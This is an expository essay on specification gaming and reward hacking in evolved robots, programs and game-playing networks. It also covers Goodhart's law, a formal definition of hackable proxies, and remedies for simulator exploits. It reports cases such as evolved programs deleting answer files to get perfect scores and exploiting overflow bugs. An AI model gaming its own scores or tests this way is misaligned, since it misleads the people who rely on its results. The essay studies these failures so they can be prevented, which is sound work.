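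Sims scored each land creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. According to Lehman and colleagues, they instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further.

A rough calculation shows that a tall robot can score well by falling over. If a uniform tower pivots on its foot and lands flat, its centre of mass moves horizontally by half the tower's height. A 10-metre tower therefore moves 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the 10-second test. Starting from a one-degree lean, it takes a little over four seconds to fall. Doubling the height doubles the score, and a mutation can do that by changing a single number. Walking needs several joints to push at the right moments, so improving one joint may not raise the score until the others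 match.

The length of the test also affects which strategy scores higher. A creature shuffling at 0.15 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in ten seconds, less than a third of the distance the tower covers by falling. In a minute the creature would cover 9 metres, while the tower would move no farther after its fall.

Sims removed the advantage of falling by letting each creature collapse before scoring began. He first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. After this change, some creatures evolved to crawl, hop or walk, and many others shuffled or rocked themselves forward. For swimming, he gave more weight to speed in the last part of the test, so that a single push at the start would not be enough to score well.

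Height also helped under a different criterion. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition*, Sims (1994) set pairs of creatures against each other in a contest for control of a cube. Some evolved to be exceptionally tall and won by falling onto the cube before their opponents could reach it.

### One tower among 1,000 walkers

An invented example shows how quickly toppling can displace walking. It uses the selection rule from the foraging experiment, simplified so that the 200 top-scoring creatures out of 1,000 each leave exactly five offspring. At the start, 999 creatures are poor walkers that cover between 0 and 1 metre in ten seconds, so they score at most 0.1 metres per second and average 0.05. The remaining creature is a 4-metre tower that topples and scores 0.2. Four out of five copies of a toppling tower also topple. The fifth has a defect, such as a joint that buckles,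 and scores close to zero. Copies of walkers walk as poorly as their parents.

| Generation | Toppling towers | Defective towers | Walkers | Parents that topple | Parents that walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 999 | 1 | 199 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 995 | 4 | 196 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 980 | 16 | 184 |
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 920 | 64 | 136 |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 680 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

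By the fifth generation, the average score has more than tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16. This would look like steady progress on a graph, even though no creature in the population can walk.

Walking has very little time to improve before this happens. Suppose a gait good enough to beat the tower needs three changes, each occurring in one copy in 100, and a creature with only one or two of them stumbles. All three occur together in one copy in a million. The walkers produce 3,575 offspring before they die out, so the chance that such a gait appears among them is about 0.4 per cent.

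The tower can win even if a good walker is present from the start. Suppose the walker scores 0.5, two and a half times the tower's score, but only 30 per cent of its copies keep the gait. Under truncation selection, the size of its lead earns it no extra copies. The walker's lineage grows by half each generation while the tower's quadruples, and the walker's has about a 32 per cent chance of dying out through bad luck, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for the tower's.

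If the walker's lineage survives and the towers never improve, the walkers fill all the parental places after about 14 generations. But towers can keep growing, and if they become 10 per cent taller each generation, they pass 10 metres in generation 10 and outscore the walkers, which by then number about 58. The towers then take every parental place and the gait disappears. The walkers would survive if they improved just as quickly, but they produce only about 570 offspring in those ten generations, compared with about 5,900 for the towers, so they have about a tenth as many chances to improve.

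These outcomes depend on the assumed numbers. If 60 per cent of the good walker's copies kept its gait, its lineage would triple each generation and fill all 200 parental places by generation 5, long before the towers could catch up. So an unintended strategy doesn't always win. It has the advantage when random genomes are more likely to produce it, when small mutations can keep improving it, and when copies are more likely to preserve it.

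In Watson and Ficici's light-seeking robots, spinning had two of these advantages over the textbook design, since random genomes were more likely to produce it and it survived copying better. The first advantage can be decisive by itself. If one random genome in 100 produces a behaviour, a first generation of 1,000 will almost certainly contain it, but if only one in a million does, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Spinning was unexpected, but it was not specification gaming, since the robots did reach the light. It also had practical advantages on the real robots, so the experiment does not show how much of its success came from being easy to find.

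### A repaired score that failed again

Krčah (2008), in *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, described an algorithm that evolves a robot's body and controller together, starting from minimal designs. When he bred creatures to jump, he at first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, and occasionally a tall, motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

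Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Yet some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores suggested jumps nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. Instead of jumping, it kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

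Both scores measured the height of something that a jump raises, but a tall body could raise it without jumping. The second score also tracked a single block, chosen before the creature moved. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have closed this loophole, because the head is near the ground when the foot is in the air. This is much easier to see after watching the creature somersault than beforehand.

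### Food and poison in alternation

The test conditions can also be flawed, even when the score is sound. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it knew when it learns something new. They evolved networks whose connections could change during an individual's life. Each network met a series of objects several times and was rewarded or punished for eating them. The researchers randomly chose which objects were edible in each generation, so that each network would have to learn the answer rather than inherit it.

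Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Lehman and colleagues explain that food and poison always alternated, so a network could use its most recent reward to switch between eating and refusing, without identifying any object.

This shortcut needs much less machinery than learning. A network that alternates has to remember one thing, whatever the number of objects. A network that learns must tell the objects apart and store a separate association for each. The shortcut may also score higher, because a learner has to taste a poisonous object at least once to find out that it is poisonous. With fewer connections, there is less for mutations to damage as well. (These comparisons are inferences from the design; Lehman and colleagues do not report measurements of them.)

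The researchers fixed this by randomising the order of the objects. If food and poison are equally common and come in random order, a network that alternates is right only half the time, while one that has learned to tell the objects apart is unaffected. The score itself was sound, since it had always measured correct choices about what to eat.

### Program repair

Evolving software without a robot body can produce the same kind of shortcut. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited processor time, and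 evolution produced programs that slept forever.

In a third case, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran, after which every program received a perfect score. Because all the scores were the same, the deletion gave the program's own lineage no advantage, and selection could no longer favour repaired programs over broken ones.

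### When a proxy can conflict with the aim

Researchers call a measure that stands in for the real aim a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when a proxy can lead in the wrong direction. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and an evolved controller is a policy in this sense. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns by the true criterion, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total by the proxy. The two criteria are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

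$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy prefers a policy that is really worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it ignores the kitchen, it never scores a worse result above a better one. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores a clean attic, worth 1, above a clean bedroom and kitchen, worth 2. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out as long as their total value is no greater than the value of any single thing it includes.

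A proxy that ignores differences in value can be harmless or harmful. Suppose it counts the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, and it is also worth more, 2.5 against 2, so the proxy and the true values don't conflict. If the kitchen is worth 3, however, the proxy still scores the attic and bedroom higher, even though cleaning the kitchen alone is worth more.

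Safe proxies are rare if any policy is allowed, including those that choose their actions partly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that two criteria that never conflict must rank all policies in the same order, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof is short if policies can remember a coin toss. Two criteria that never conflict share a best policy and a worst policy. A mixed policy can toss a biased coin at the start to choose between these two, and changing the bias moves its value smoothly from one extreme to the other. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same true value as some mixture and the same proxy value as some mixture. If these were different mixtures, one halfway between them would be better than $\pi$ by one criterion and worse by the other, which is a conflict. So each policy matches a single mixture on both criteria, and the two criteria must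 agree on the whole ranking.

The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies. As long as they do not all behave identically, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true criterion and is not constant.

The definition applies directly to evolution, since it needs only two ways of scoring the same controllers. In the toy example, the 4-metre tower has a higher average velocity than any of the poor walkers but cannot walk, so velocity is a hackable proxy for walking. The theorems carry over less well. An evolved controller is usually a fixed network that does not choose its actions at random, and a 240-bit genome allows only a finite number of controllers, so the more favourable theorem is the relevant one. Under that theorem a safe proxy must exist, but the experimenter may not have found it, and with more than $10^{72}$ possible genomes nobody can check every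 pair.

Both theorems also assume that the world has a finite number of states and that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards earned at each step. The foraging robots' score, steps at food minus steps at poison, was such a sum. Average velocity over a fixed time is in effect one too. Krčah's score, the greatest height reached, was not a sum of this kind unless the description of the current state includes the highest point reached so far.

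A more important gap is that a proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if a search would never find them. The definition alone therefore could not have predicted that Sims would get towers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, and they propose measures that account for how likely a search is to find each policy. In an evolving population, that likelihood depends on which genomes are common, which mutations are possible and which behaviours survive copying.

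### Goodhart's law under selection

Goodhart's law, the best-known informal account of proxy failure, comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They model selection as keeping everything above a threshold on the measure, and describe evolutionary selection as a related case in which each generation arises from the states selected in the previous one.

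The regressional kind occurs whenever the measure equals the goal plus random noise:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Selecting for high $M$ also selects for favourable noise. If $G$ and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the expected value of $G$ is half of $M$, so an individual that scores 4 has an expected $G$ of 2. Selection still improves $G$, but by less than it raises $M$. Offspring also do not inherit any part of the noise that is due to luck.

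In the extremal kind, selection pushes the measure into a range where it relates differently to the goal. Falling over gives a creature half a metre tall an average velocity of only 0.025 metres per second, so differences in score among such creatures mostly reflect how well they move. For a creature 10 metres tall, falling gives 0.5 metres per second, and height determines the score. An experimenter who checked the fitness function on a random first generation of small creatures would have found that it worked. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sharp.

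Repeated selection makes extremal failures more likely than a single round does. Selecting once from 1,000 random creatures can only pick the tallest of those 1,000. Evolution varies that creature's descendants and selects again, so after 50 generations the population may be far outside its original range. A tall body is also heritable, unlike a lucky start, so its contribution to the score accumulates.

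*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines how the result depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. It finds only a weak version of the law if the gap follows a normal distribution. If the gap follows a power law, in which huge values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, and has a thicker tail than the goal, then measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The toy population is too simple to follow a power law, but it resembles this case because the gap between score and walking ability is zero for 999 creatures and large for one, which has the highest score and cannot walk.

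The other two mechanisms fit selection less well. Causal failures happen when someone intervenes in the system, for example when a teacher changes the grades instead of improving what the pupils know. The program that deleted the answer files did something similar, although the interference came from the program rather than the experimenter. Adversarial failures involve an agent with its own goals responding to the regulator's choice of measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. Selection can produce a similar outcome without any such goal. A tower has no representation of its score, and towers spread only because the experimenter copies them.

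### Detailed scores and bare scores

An experimenter might try to prevent unintended strategies by specifying the desired behaviour in more detail. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2009) classifies fitness functions by how much prior knowledge of the solution they contain. Training sets contain the most, since they give the correct output for each input. Behavioural functions score particular reactions, for instance adding points when a robot turns away from an object in front of it. Tailored functions measure how much of the task the robot completes. Aggregate functions need the least prior knowledge and score only overall success or failure.

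Behavioural functions often combine many terms in a weighted sum, so a high value on one term can compensate for a low value on another. If Floreano and Mondada had averaged the speed, straightness and distance factors in their navigation formula instead of multiplying them, a robot standing still in an open space would have scored $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67$. A robot driving at 60 per cent of full speed, with a straightness factor of 0.8 and a distance factor of 0.6, would have scored the same. With multiplication, the stationary robot scores 0 and the moving one 0.29.

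Each extra term is also a guess about how the robot should solve the task. If the guess is wrong, the term penalises good solutions the designer did not think of. A straightness term in the light-seeking experiment would have lowered the spinning robots' scores, even though spinning worked well.

Aggregate functions avoid these guesses, but they may give every random controller the same score. Suppose one random controller in 100,000 completes a task, and the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a controller that almost succeeds scores the same as one that never moves. A first generation of 1,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing a success. Without one, all the scores are zero, selection picks parents at random, and the population drifts. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem.

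One compromise is to begin with a simpler task and change the fitness function as the population improves. This restricts the course of evolution, so the solutions tend to be less novel. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* recommends keeping several objectives separate instead of adding them up. It reports that this avoids the premature convergence that combined scores can cause, and that additional objectives can guide the early generations.

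Scores with few terms can also be gamed. Sims and Krčah each used a single quantity and did not prescribe any particular movement. Their scores still did not fully capture the aim, because a robot can reach a high average velocity without walking, and one of its blocks can be high off the ground without a jump. The number of terms seems to matter less than whether some easy behaviour satisfies all of them.

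Designers also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state, so evolution can meet the written criteria with a result that people in the field would reject at a glance. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved lens system that met its formal specification and performed twice as well as designs previously identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. In a geophysics project, Marc Schoenauer tried to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, using a standard criterion from geology. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert rejected them as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with any experience of seismic data would accept.

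### How often it happens

Most of these cases come from one collection. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call "greatest hits". The stories are first-hand and fact-checked, and cover work by more than 50 researchers. They are good evidence that specification gaming happens in many different systems.

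*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* does not show how often high scores come from unintended strategies. The organisers asked for surprises, and nobody counted the experiments in which the intended behaviour evolved without trouble. They received 90 submissions, and the selection favoured the most striking stories. Only some of the 32 chosen concern a badly chosen fitness function. Others are about software bugs, solutions that were better than expected, or similarities to biology. The paper says that fitness functions that don't match the intended goal are probably the most common source of surprise, but this could be true whether a high or a low proportion of experiments produce unintended strategies.

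There is also a bias towards underreporting gaming, because researchers tend to treat it as an obstacle, correct the fitness function and publish only the final experiment. Lehman and colleagues put the collection together partly for this reason, but it would still leave out gaming that nobody noticed.

The closest thing to a measured rate of reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues, as summarised by Skalse and colleagues, built proxy rewards by hand for a range of environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. These settings were not a random sample, because the researchers constructed the proxies to study hacking. Even for a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 21 to 86 per cent.

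No one seems to have published a comparable count for evolved controllers. To produce one, researchers would have to run the same experiment many times with different random starting populations, decide in advance what counts as the intended behaviour, and watch the best individual from every run. Sims did part of this when he ran many separate evolutions for each task and inspected the most successful creatures from each, but he described the kinds of movement he saw without counting how many runs produced each.

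## Flaws in simulators and hardware that evolution exploits

In some experiments the score was reasonable but the simulator contained errors, and the individuals that triggered those errors scored highest. Sims's creatures that gained speed by falling over exploited a problem with the score instead, since a tower of real blocks would have fallen in much the same way.

Experimenters often evolve robots in simulation first, because a computer can run the tests much faster than real time. The simulator divides time into short steps. At each step it calculates the forces on every part of the body, updates the speeds and positions, and checks for collisions. The results are approximate and may be accurate only for ordinary movements.

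Selection acts on whatever score the program computes. If a rounding error gives a creature extra speed, that speed enters the score in the same way as speed gained by pushing against the ground. Nothing in the calculation marks it as illegitimate, so for the evolving population the error is simply part of physics. One way to write this is

$$S(c) = R(c) + e(c)$$

where $S(c)$ is the score of controller $c$ in simulation, $R(c)$ is the score it would get on a real robot, and $e(c)$ is the simulator's error for that controller. Unlike a lucky starting position, the same genome tends to trigger the same error in every test, so offspring inherit $e(c)$ along with $R(c)$.

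A simulator can be accurate for almost every controller and still be unsafe to use for selection. Suppose it is significantly wrong for only one random controller in 10,000. An experimenter who compared simulation with reality for 100 random controllers would have a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. A run that tested 30,000 random controllers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that triggered the error, and selection would then make more copies of that controller.

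### Swimming on integration errors

When Sims evolved swimming creatures, his simulator at first used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion step by step. It assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. Lehman and colleagues report that the method worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate in faster motion. Some creatures quickly twitched small body parts and gained "free energy", which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

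The simplest example of the error is a part that swings back and forth on a spring. Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its velocity, $h$ the length of a step, and $\omega$ a number proportional to how many times it swings per second. The Euler method computes

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

The energy of the part, per unit of mass, is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and for an ideal spring it never changes. Substituting the two updates into this formula gives

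$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

so the energy grows at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once every two seconds gains about 10 per cent in energy per second. A part that swings five times a second multiplies its energy by about 12,000 in the same time.

Drag from the water would remove some of this energy, but the Euler method can also get drag wrong. If drag is proportional to speed, with coefficient $c$ on a part of mass $m$, each step multiplies the part's velocity by $1 - hc/m$. When $hc/m$ exceeds 2, the drag reverses the motion and makes it faster. Drag depends on surface area and mass on volume, so $c/m$ is largest for small parts. Lehman and colleagues do not say which part of Sims's calculation failed, so these calculations only illustrate how such errors arise. They show why small, fast-moving parts would benefit, and why selection could reach the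 exploit gradually, because each mutation that made a part smaller or faster would add a little speed.

Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method, Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, which evaluates the forces several times within each step. He also had to fix the collision code, because creatures selected for jumping had knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a way that triggered an error and threw them into the air. After these repairs, creatures evolved many ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) links to a video that includes outtakes of creatures scoring well by unexpected means.

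### Soft robots pushed up by the ground

In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes, called voxels, within a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Some voxels swelled and shrank rhythmically by 20 per cent, like muscle. Others were passive and either soft or stiff. Fitness was normally the distance a robot's centre of mass moved in ten cycles of swelling and shrinking. Each run had a population of 30 and lasted 1,000 generations, which allows about 30,000 tests.

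To save computing time, the simulator set the length of its time step by the number of voxels in a robot, using shorter steps for large robots because it treated them as less stable. Lehman and colleagues describe how robots evolved to exploit this rule. The robots shrank to a few voxels, so the simulator used long steps, and their lowest voxels could sink into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force, which made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

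If the ground is modelled as a spring of stiffness $k$, the extra energy could come from voxels sinking into it within a single time step. In an accurate simulation, an undamped spring absorbs as much energy from a falling voxel as it returns when the voxel rises. If the voxel sinks to a depth $d$ within one step, the spring absorbs nothing on the way down but can return up to $\tfrac{1}{2}kd^2$. A voxel falling at speed $v$ can sink by up to $vh$ in a step of length $h$, so the maximum extra energy grows with the square of the step length, and a step ten times as long can give up to 100 times as much.

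No gene encoded the step length, but robots inherited it because it depended on their body size. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted how the step length was calculated.

An exploit like this could easily be mistaken for a legitimate result. In one version of the published experiment, Cheney and colleagues multiplied the distance a robot covered by the fraction of the block it left empty, so a robot of 400 voxels kept 60 per cent of its distance. That penalty would also have favoured small bodies. In one published gait, a long robot moves forward by bouncing its back section up and down, which might look suspicious to somebody who knew about the vibrating robots. An experimenter would have to examine the contact forces, or repeat the test with much shorter time steps, to tell whether the gait was efficient or relied on a simulation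 error.

### An aircraft brake and numbers that wrap round

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for stopping aircraft on a carrier's deck. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to slow the aircraft quickly but safely. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once and seemed to work even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator.

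A computer stores a number in a limited number of bits, and some numbers are too large to fit. In 16 bits, for example, the largest whole number is 65,535, and adding one gives 0. This is called overflow, and it affected how Feldt's simulator calculated the force where the hook meets the cable. If a program braked with enormous force, the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero, and therefore no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, so the program got a perfect score.

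Overflow probably explains why the solutions came so quickly, because it needs only a very large output, which a random program can easily produce, while good braking has to vary with the speed and weight of the aircraft. A simulator can prevent this by rejecting any run in which a value goes outside its permitted range. Lehman and colleagues do not describe Feldt's own repair, but they report that the episode led to proposals for using evolution to find bugs and clarify requirements, which became early works in search-based software engineering.

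### A million points in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics* (2018), Patryk Chrabaszcz and colleagues at the University of Freiburg trained networks to play Atari games using evolution strategies, which adjust a network's weights towards random changes that scored well. Each network had about 1.7 million parameters. In each round, the computer tested 798 randomly altered copies and used the 50 best to determine the next version. The researchers trained three networks per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors.

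In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. One network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in a way that looked random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points by the time limit. The previous best was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The game's counter shows at most 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Neither the researchers nor the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, knew of the bug.

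The network triggered the exploit only some of the time. The researchers tested the same weights in 30 games, varying the number of idle moves at the start up to a maximum of 30, and 22 of the games ended with low scores. The best of the three trained networks averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight games at about 960,000 points and 22 at about 10,000 would give that average. The other two networks averaged about 16,700 and 5,100, so training did not always produce the exploit.

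Another network in the same study repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the edge. According to *Back to Basics*, the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from the enemy's death to win the life back. Lehman and colleagues, a group that includes Chrabaszcz, write instead that the game failed to count the lost life, which they call a known bug. If *Back to Basics* is right, the network was using the game's ordinary rules.

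The researchers published videos of both strategies rather than altering the game. It isn't obvious that there was any error $e(c)$, as defined in the equation above, because the Atari program is the game itself and not a model of something else. The points were real but no longer reflected skill at the intended game, so the case also resembles a badly chosen fitness function.

### Repairs that uncovered another flaw

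Fixing one flaw in a simulator leaves any unnoticed flaws in place. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a well-tested model of the forces between them. Lehman and colleagues report that the search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next results, which also had very low energy, violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

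In the video game NERO, players could train robots by evolution and were encouraged to build walls for them to navigate around. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. This was possible because of a little-known bug in the game engine, and after the developers fixed it, the robots walked around the walls.

Evolution can also exploit flaws in other programs. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row contest on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the game.

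### Circuits that depended on their surroundings

Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on an FPGA, a physical chip whose internal connections can be changed in software, to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly, but Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. Thompson also switched off elements that were not connected to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but its performance got worse. The circuit apparently used subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts that a designer would have treated as separate.

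Thompson's circuits ran on a physical chip, so none of this was a simulation error. Circuit designers usually treat a chip as a set of isolated switches that behave identically on every copy. Thompson's test did not enforce that assumption. Every candidate ran on the same chip in the same room, so a circuit that depended on that chip's peculiarities scored as well as one that would have worked anywhere. Testing each circuit on several chips at several temperatures would have lowered the scores of circuits with that dependence.

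In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a similarly unexpected result from trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. Some of their circuits produced the right kind of output by picking up and amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own. The conducting tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial.

Whether such a circuit is a valid solution depends on what the experimenter wants it for. Lehman and colleagues classify Thompson's circuit as unexpected but valid, which is fair for one chip in one laboratory, but it would fail as a design to copy onto other chips. Bird and Layzell's circuits were working radio receivers, which is notable for anyone interested in how new senses evolve. They were not oscillators, because they would have stopped working when somebody switched off the computers.

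### Arms that worked around a disabled part

Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that collects many different behaviours instead of a single best one, to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. They then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting that the arm could only push the box clumsily. The algorithm found movements in which the arm swept the gripper across the table and struck the box so that the impact forced the fingers apart and they closed around it. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

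Risto Miikkulainen and David Moriarty found another workaround in 1996 while evolving networks to make a simulated arm reach a point in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long as before. They watched the arm and discovered that the change had accidentally disabled its main motor, so it could not turn directly towards distant targets. Instead it moved its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, and the inertia turned the whole robot a little. It repeated this until it arrived. (Friction at the base would explain why the movement worked. A slow swing exerts too little twisting force to turn the base, and a quick one exerts enough.)

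Both arms achieved the stated goal, but Lehman and colleagues list them under unintended debugging. The researchers could count the box movements as valid if they wanted to know what a damaged arm can still do, but not if they disabled the gripper to rule out grasping. The inertial movement revealed a bug, but it was also a legitimate way to reach the target with a broken motor, provided the simulator calculated friction and inertia correctly. An overflow exploit has no such use, because real brakes that pulled with enormous force would wreck the aircraft.

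### The reality gap

Most differences between a simulator and the world are less dramatic than these, but together they can make a good controller fail. The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller evolved in simulation runs on a physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) groups its causes into four areas: how bodies move, what sensors report, how motors respond, and how the whole system is put together.

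Selection widens the gap, because it favours controllers for which the simulator is wrong in a helpful direction. This is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law, with the simulator's error as the noise. If $R$ and $e$ vary independently and follow bell curves, the share of the selected controllers' advantage that comes from error is

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_e$ are their standard deviations. If errors vary a third as much as real performance, a tenth of the advantage disappears on the real robot. Rare, very large errors such as Feldt's overflow are worse than this formula suggests, because they can account for almost the entire score.

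The gap between simulation and reality can sometimes be overcome. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* notes that training in simulation played a key part in producing drone controllers that beat human champions at racing. Those controllers learned to fly a given drone instead of evolving, but they also had to transfer from simulation to a real machine.

### Noise and randomised simulators

In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi at Sussex proposed making simulators unreliable on purpose. He had first worked with Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey to evolve Khepera controllers in simulations with no noise, about the same noise as the real robot, and twice that amount. The controllers transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise was close to the real level. Too much noise can also do harm, because a controller may come to depend on it.

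Jakobi's later "minimal simulations" divide the features of the simulated world into two groups. The first contains features the behaviour should depend on, such as the distance to a wall. The simulator has to model these reasonably well, and it varies them slightly from trial to trial so that controllers tolerate small inaccuracies. It varies all other features so widely between trials that a controller relying on them will do badly. The simulator can then be crude and fast, because successful controllers don't use the details it gets wrong. Jakobi used this method to evolve a Khepera controller that detected a light on one side of a corridor and turned towards that side at the next junction, and it worked on the real robot.

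Varying the simulated world between trials can remove an exploit. Suppose one controller scores 1.0 at a particular level of friction, which occurs in one in ten of the simulated worlds, and 0.2 at every other level. A second controller scores 0.6 everywhere. If the simulator always uses the favourable friction, the first controller wins. If scores are averaged over all the worlds, it gets only 0.28 and loses.

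Researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning call this domain randomisation. *Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) uses it to design bodies and controllers for four-legged robots that are meant to run on hardware without retraining. The researchers chose the ranges of the simulator's parameters from tests on real robots and added noise to the sensor readings. They also counted the robot's fixed electrical consumption along with the mechanical work of its legs, so that energy savings in simulation would correspond to savings in reality.

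The researchers used randomisation only in the first of the method's two steps, when they trained one controller to handle many bodies. They switched it off while comparing the bodies, so that differences in performance would reflect the design and not chance variation in conditions. This makes the comparison more precise, but a body could then win because it suits the simulator's default settings.

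Randomising a simulator's parameters protects only against errors that change with those parameters. Varying the friction would not have stopped Sims's swimmers from exploiting the Euler method, because it adds energy to a fast-moving part at every level of friction. Randomising the time step might have helped.

### Checking transfer during evolution

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed a different remedy, the transferability approach. A simulator is usually accurate for some behaviours and inaccurate for others, so the approach confines evolution to the behaviours that are simulated accurately.

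The experimenters occasionally run a controller on the real robot and record how far its behaviour departs from the simulation. A statistical model uses these few tests to estimate the discrepancy for every other controller, on the assumption that controllers that behave alike in simulation will transfer about equally well to the real robot. Selection then favours both a high score in simulation and a small predicted discrepancy. The experimenters periodically update the model with new tests on the hardware, as Silva, Correia and Christensen (2017) describe in *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*.

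Koos and his colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot in a maze and on a four-legged walking robot. In both cases, about ten tests on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed and transferred well, far fewer than testing every individual on hardware would require. However, the method will tend to avoid behaviours that the simulator models badly, and the best real behaviour may be one of them.

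### Evolving on the robots themselves

Testing every controller on hardware removes simulation error, but it is slow. Evolution took more than 30 hours to produce a controller that drove Floreano and Mondada's Khepera robot smoothly round its corridor. Silva and colleagues tried to reduce this to an hour. They used Thymio II robots, which are small and two-wheeled, and added a single-board computer to each one to run the evolutionary algorithm on the robot itself. An hour allowed 120 tests of 30 seconds each.

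There were three tasks. In navigation, the robot had to drive fast and straight without hitting anything, and a score above 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. In homing, it had to find a target area with a radius of 5 cm and stay there for three seconds. In aggregation, three robots had to gather at the same end of the arena and stay there for three seconds.

Some runs began with random controllers. Others began with the best controller from one of three simulations. One simulation used perfect sensor readings, another added random noise of up to about 5 per cent, and the third used readings recorded from real robots. The researchers repeated each combination five times.

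| Starting controller | Successful tests, navigation | Homing | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.0% | 3.7% | 11.5% |
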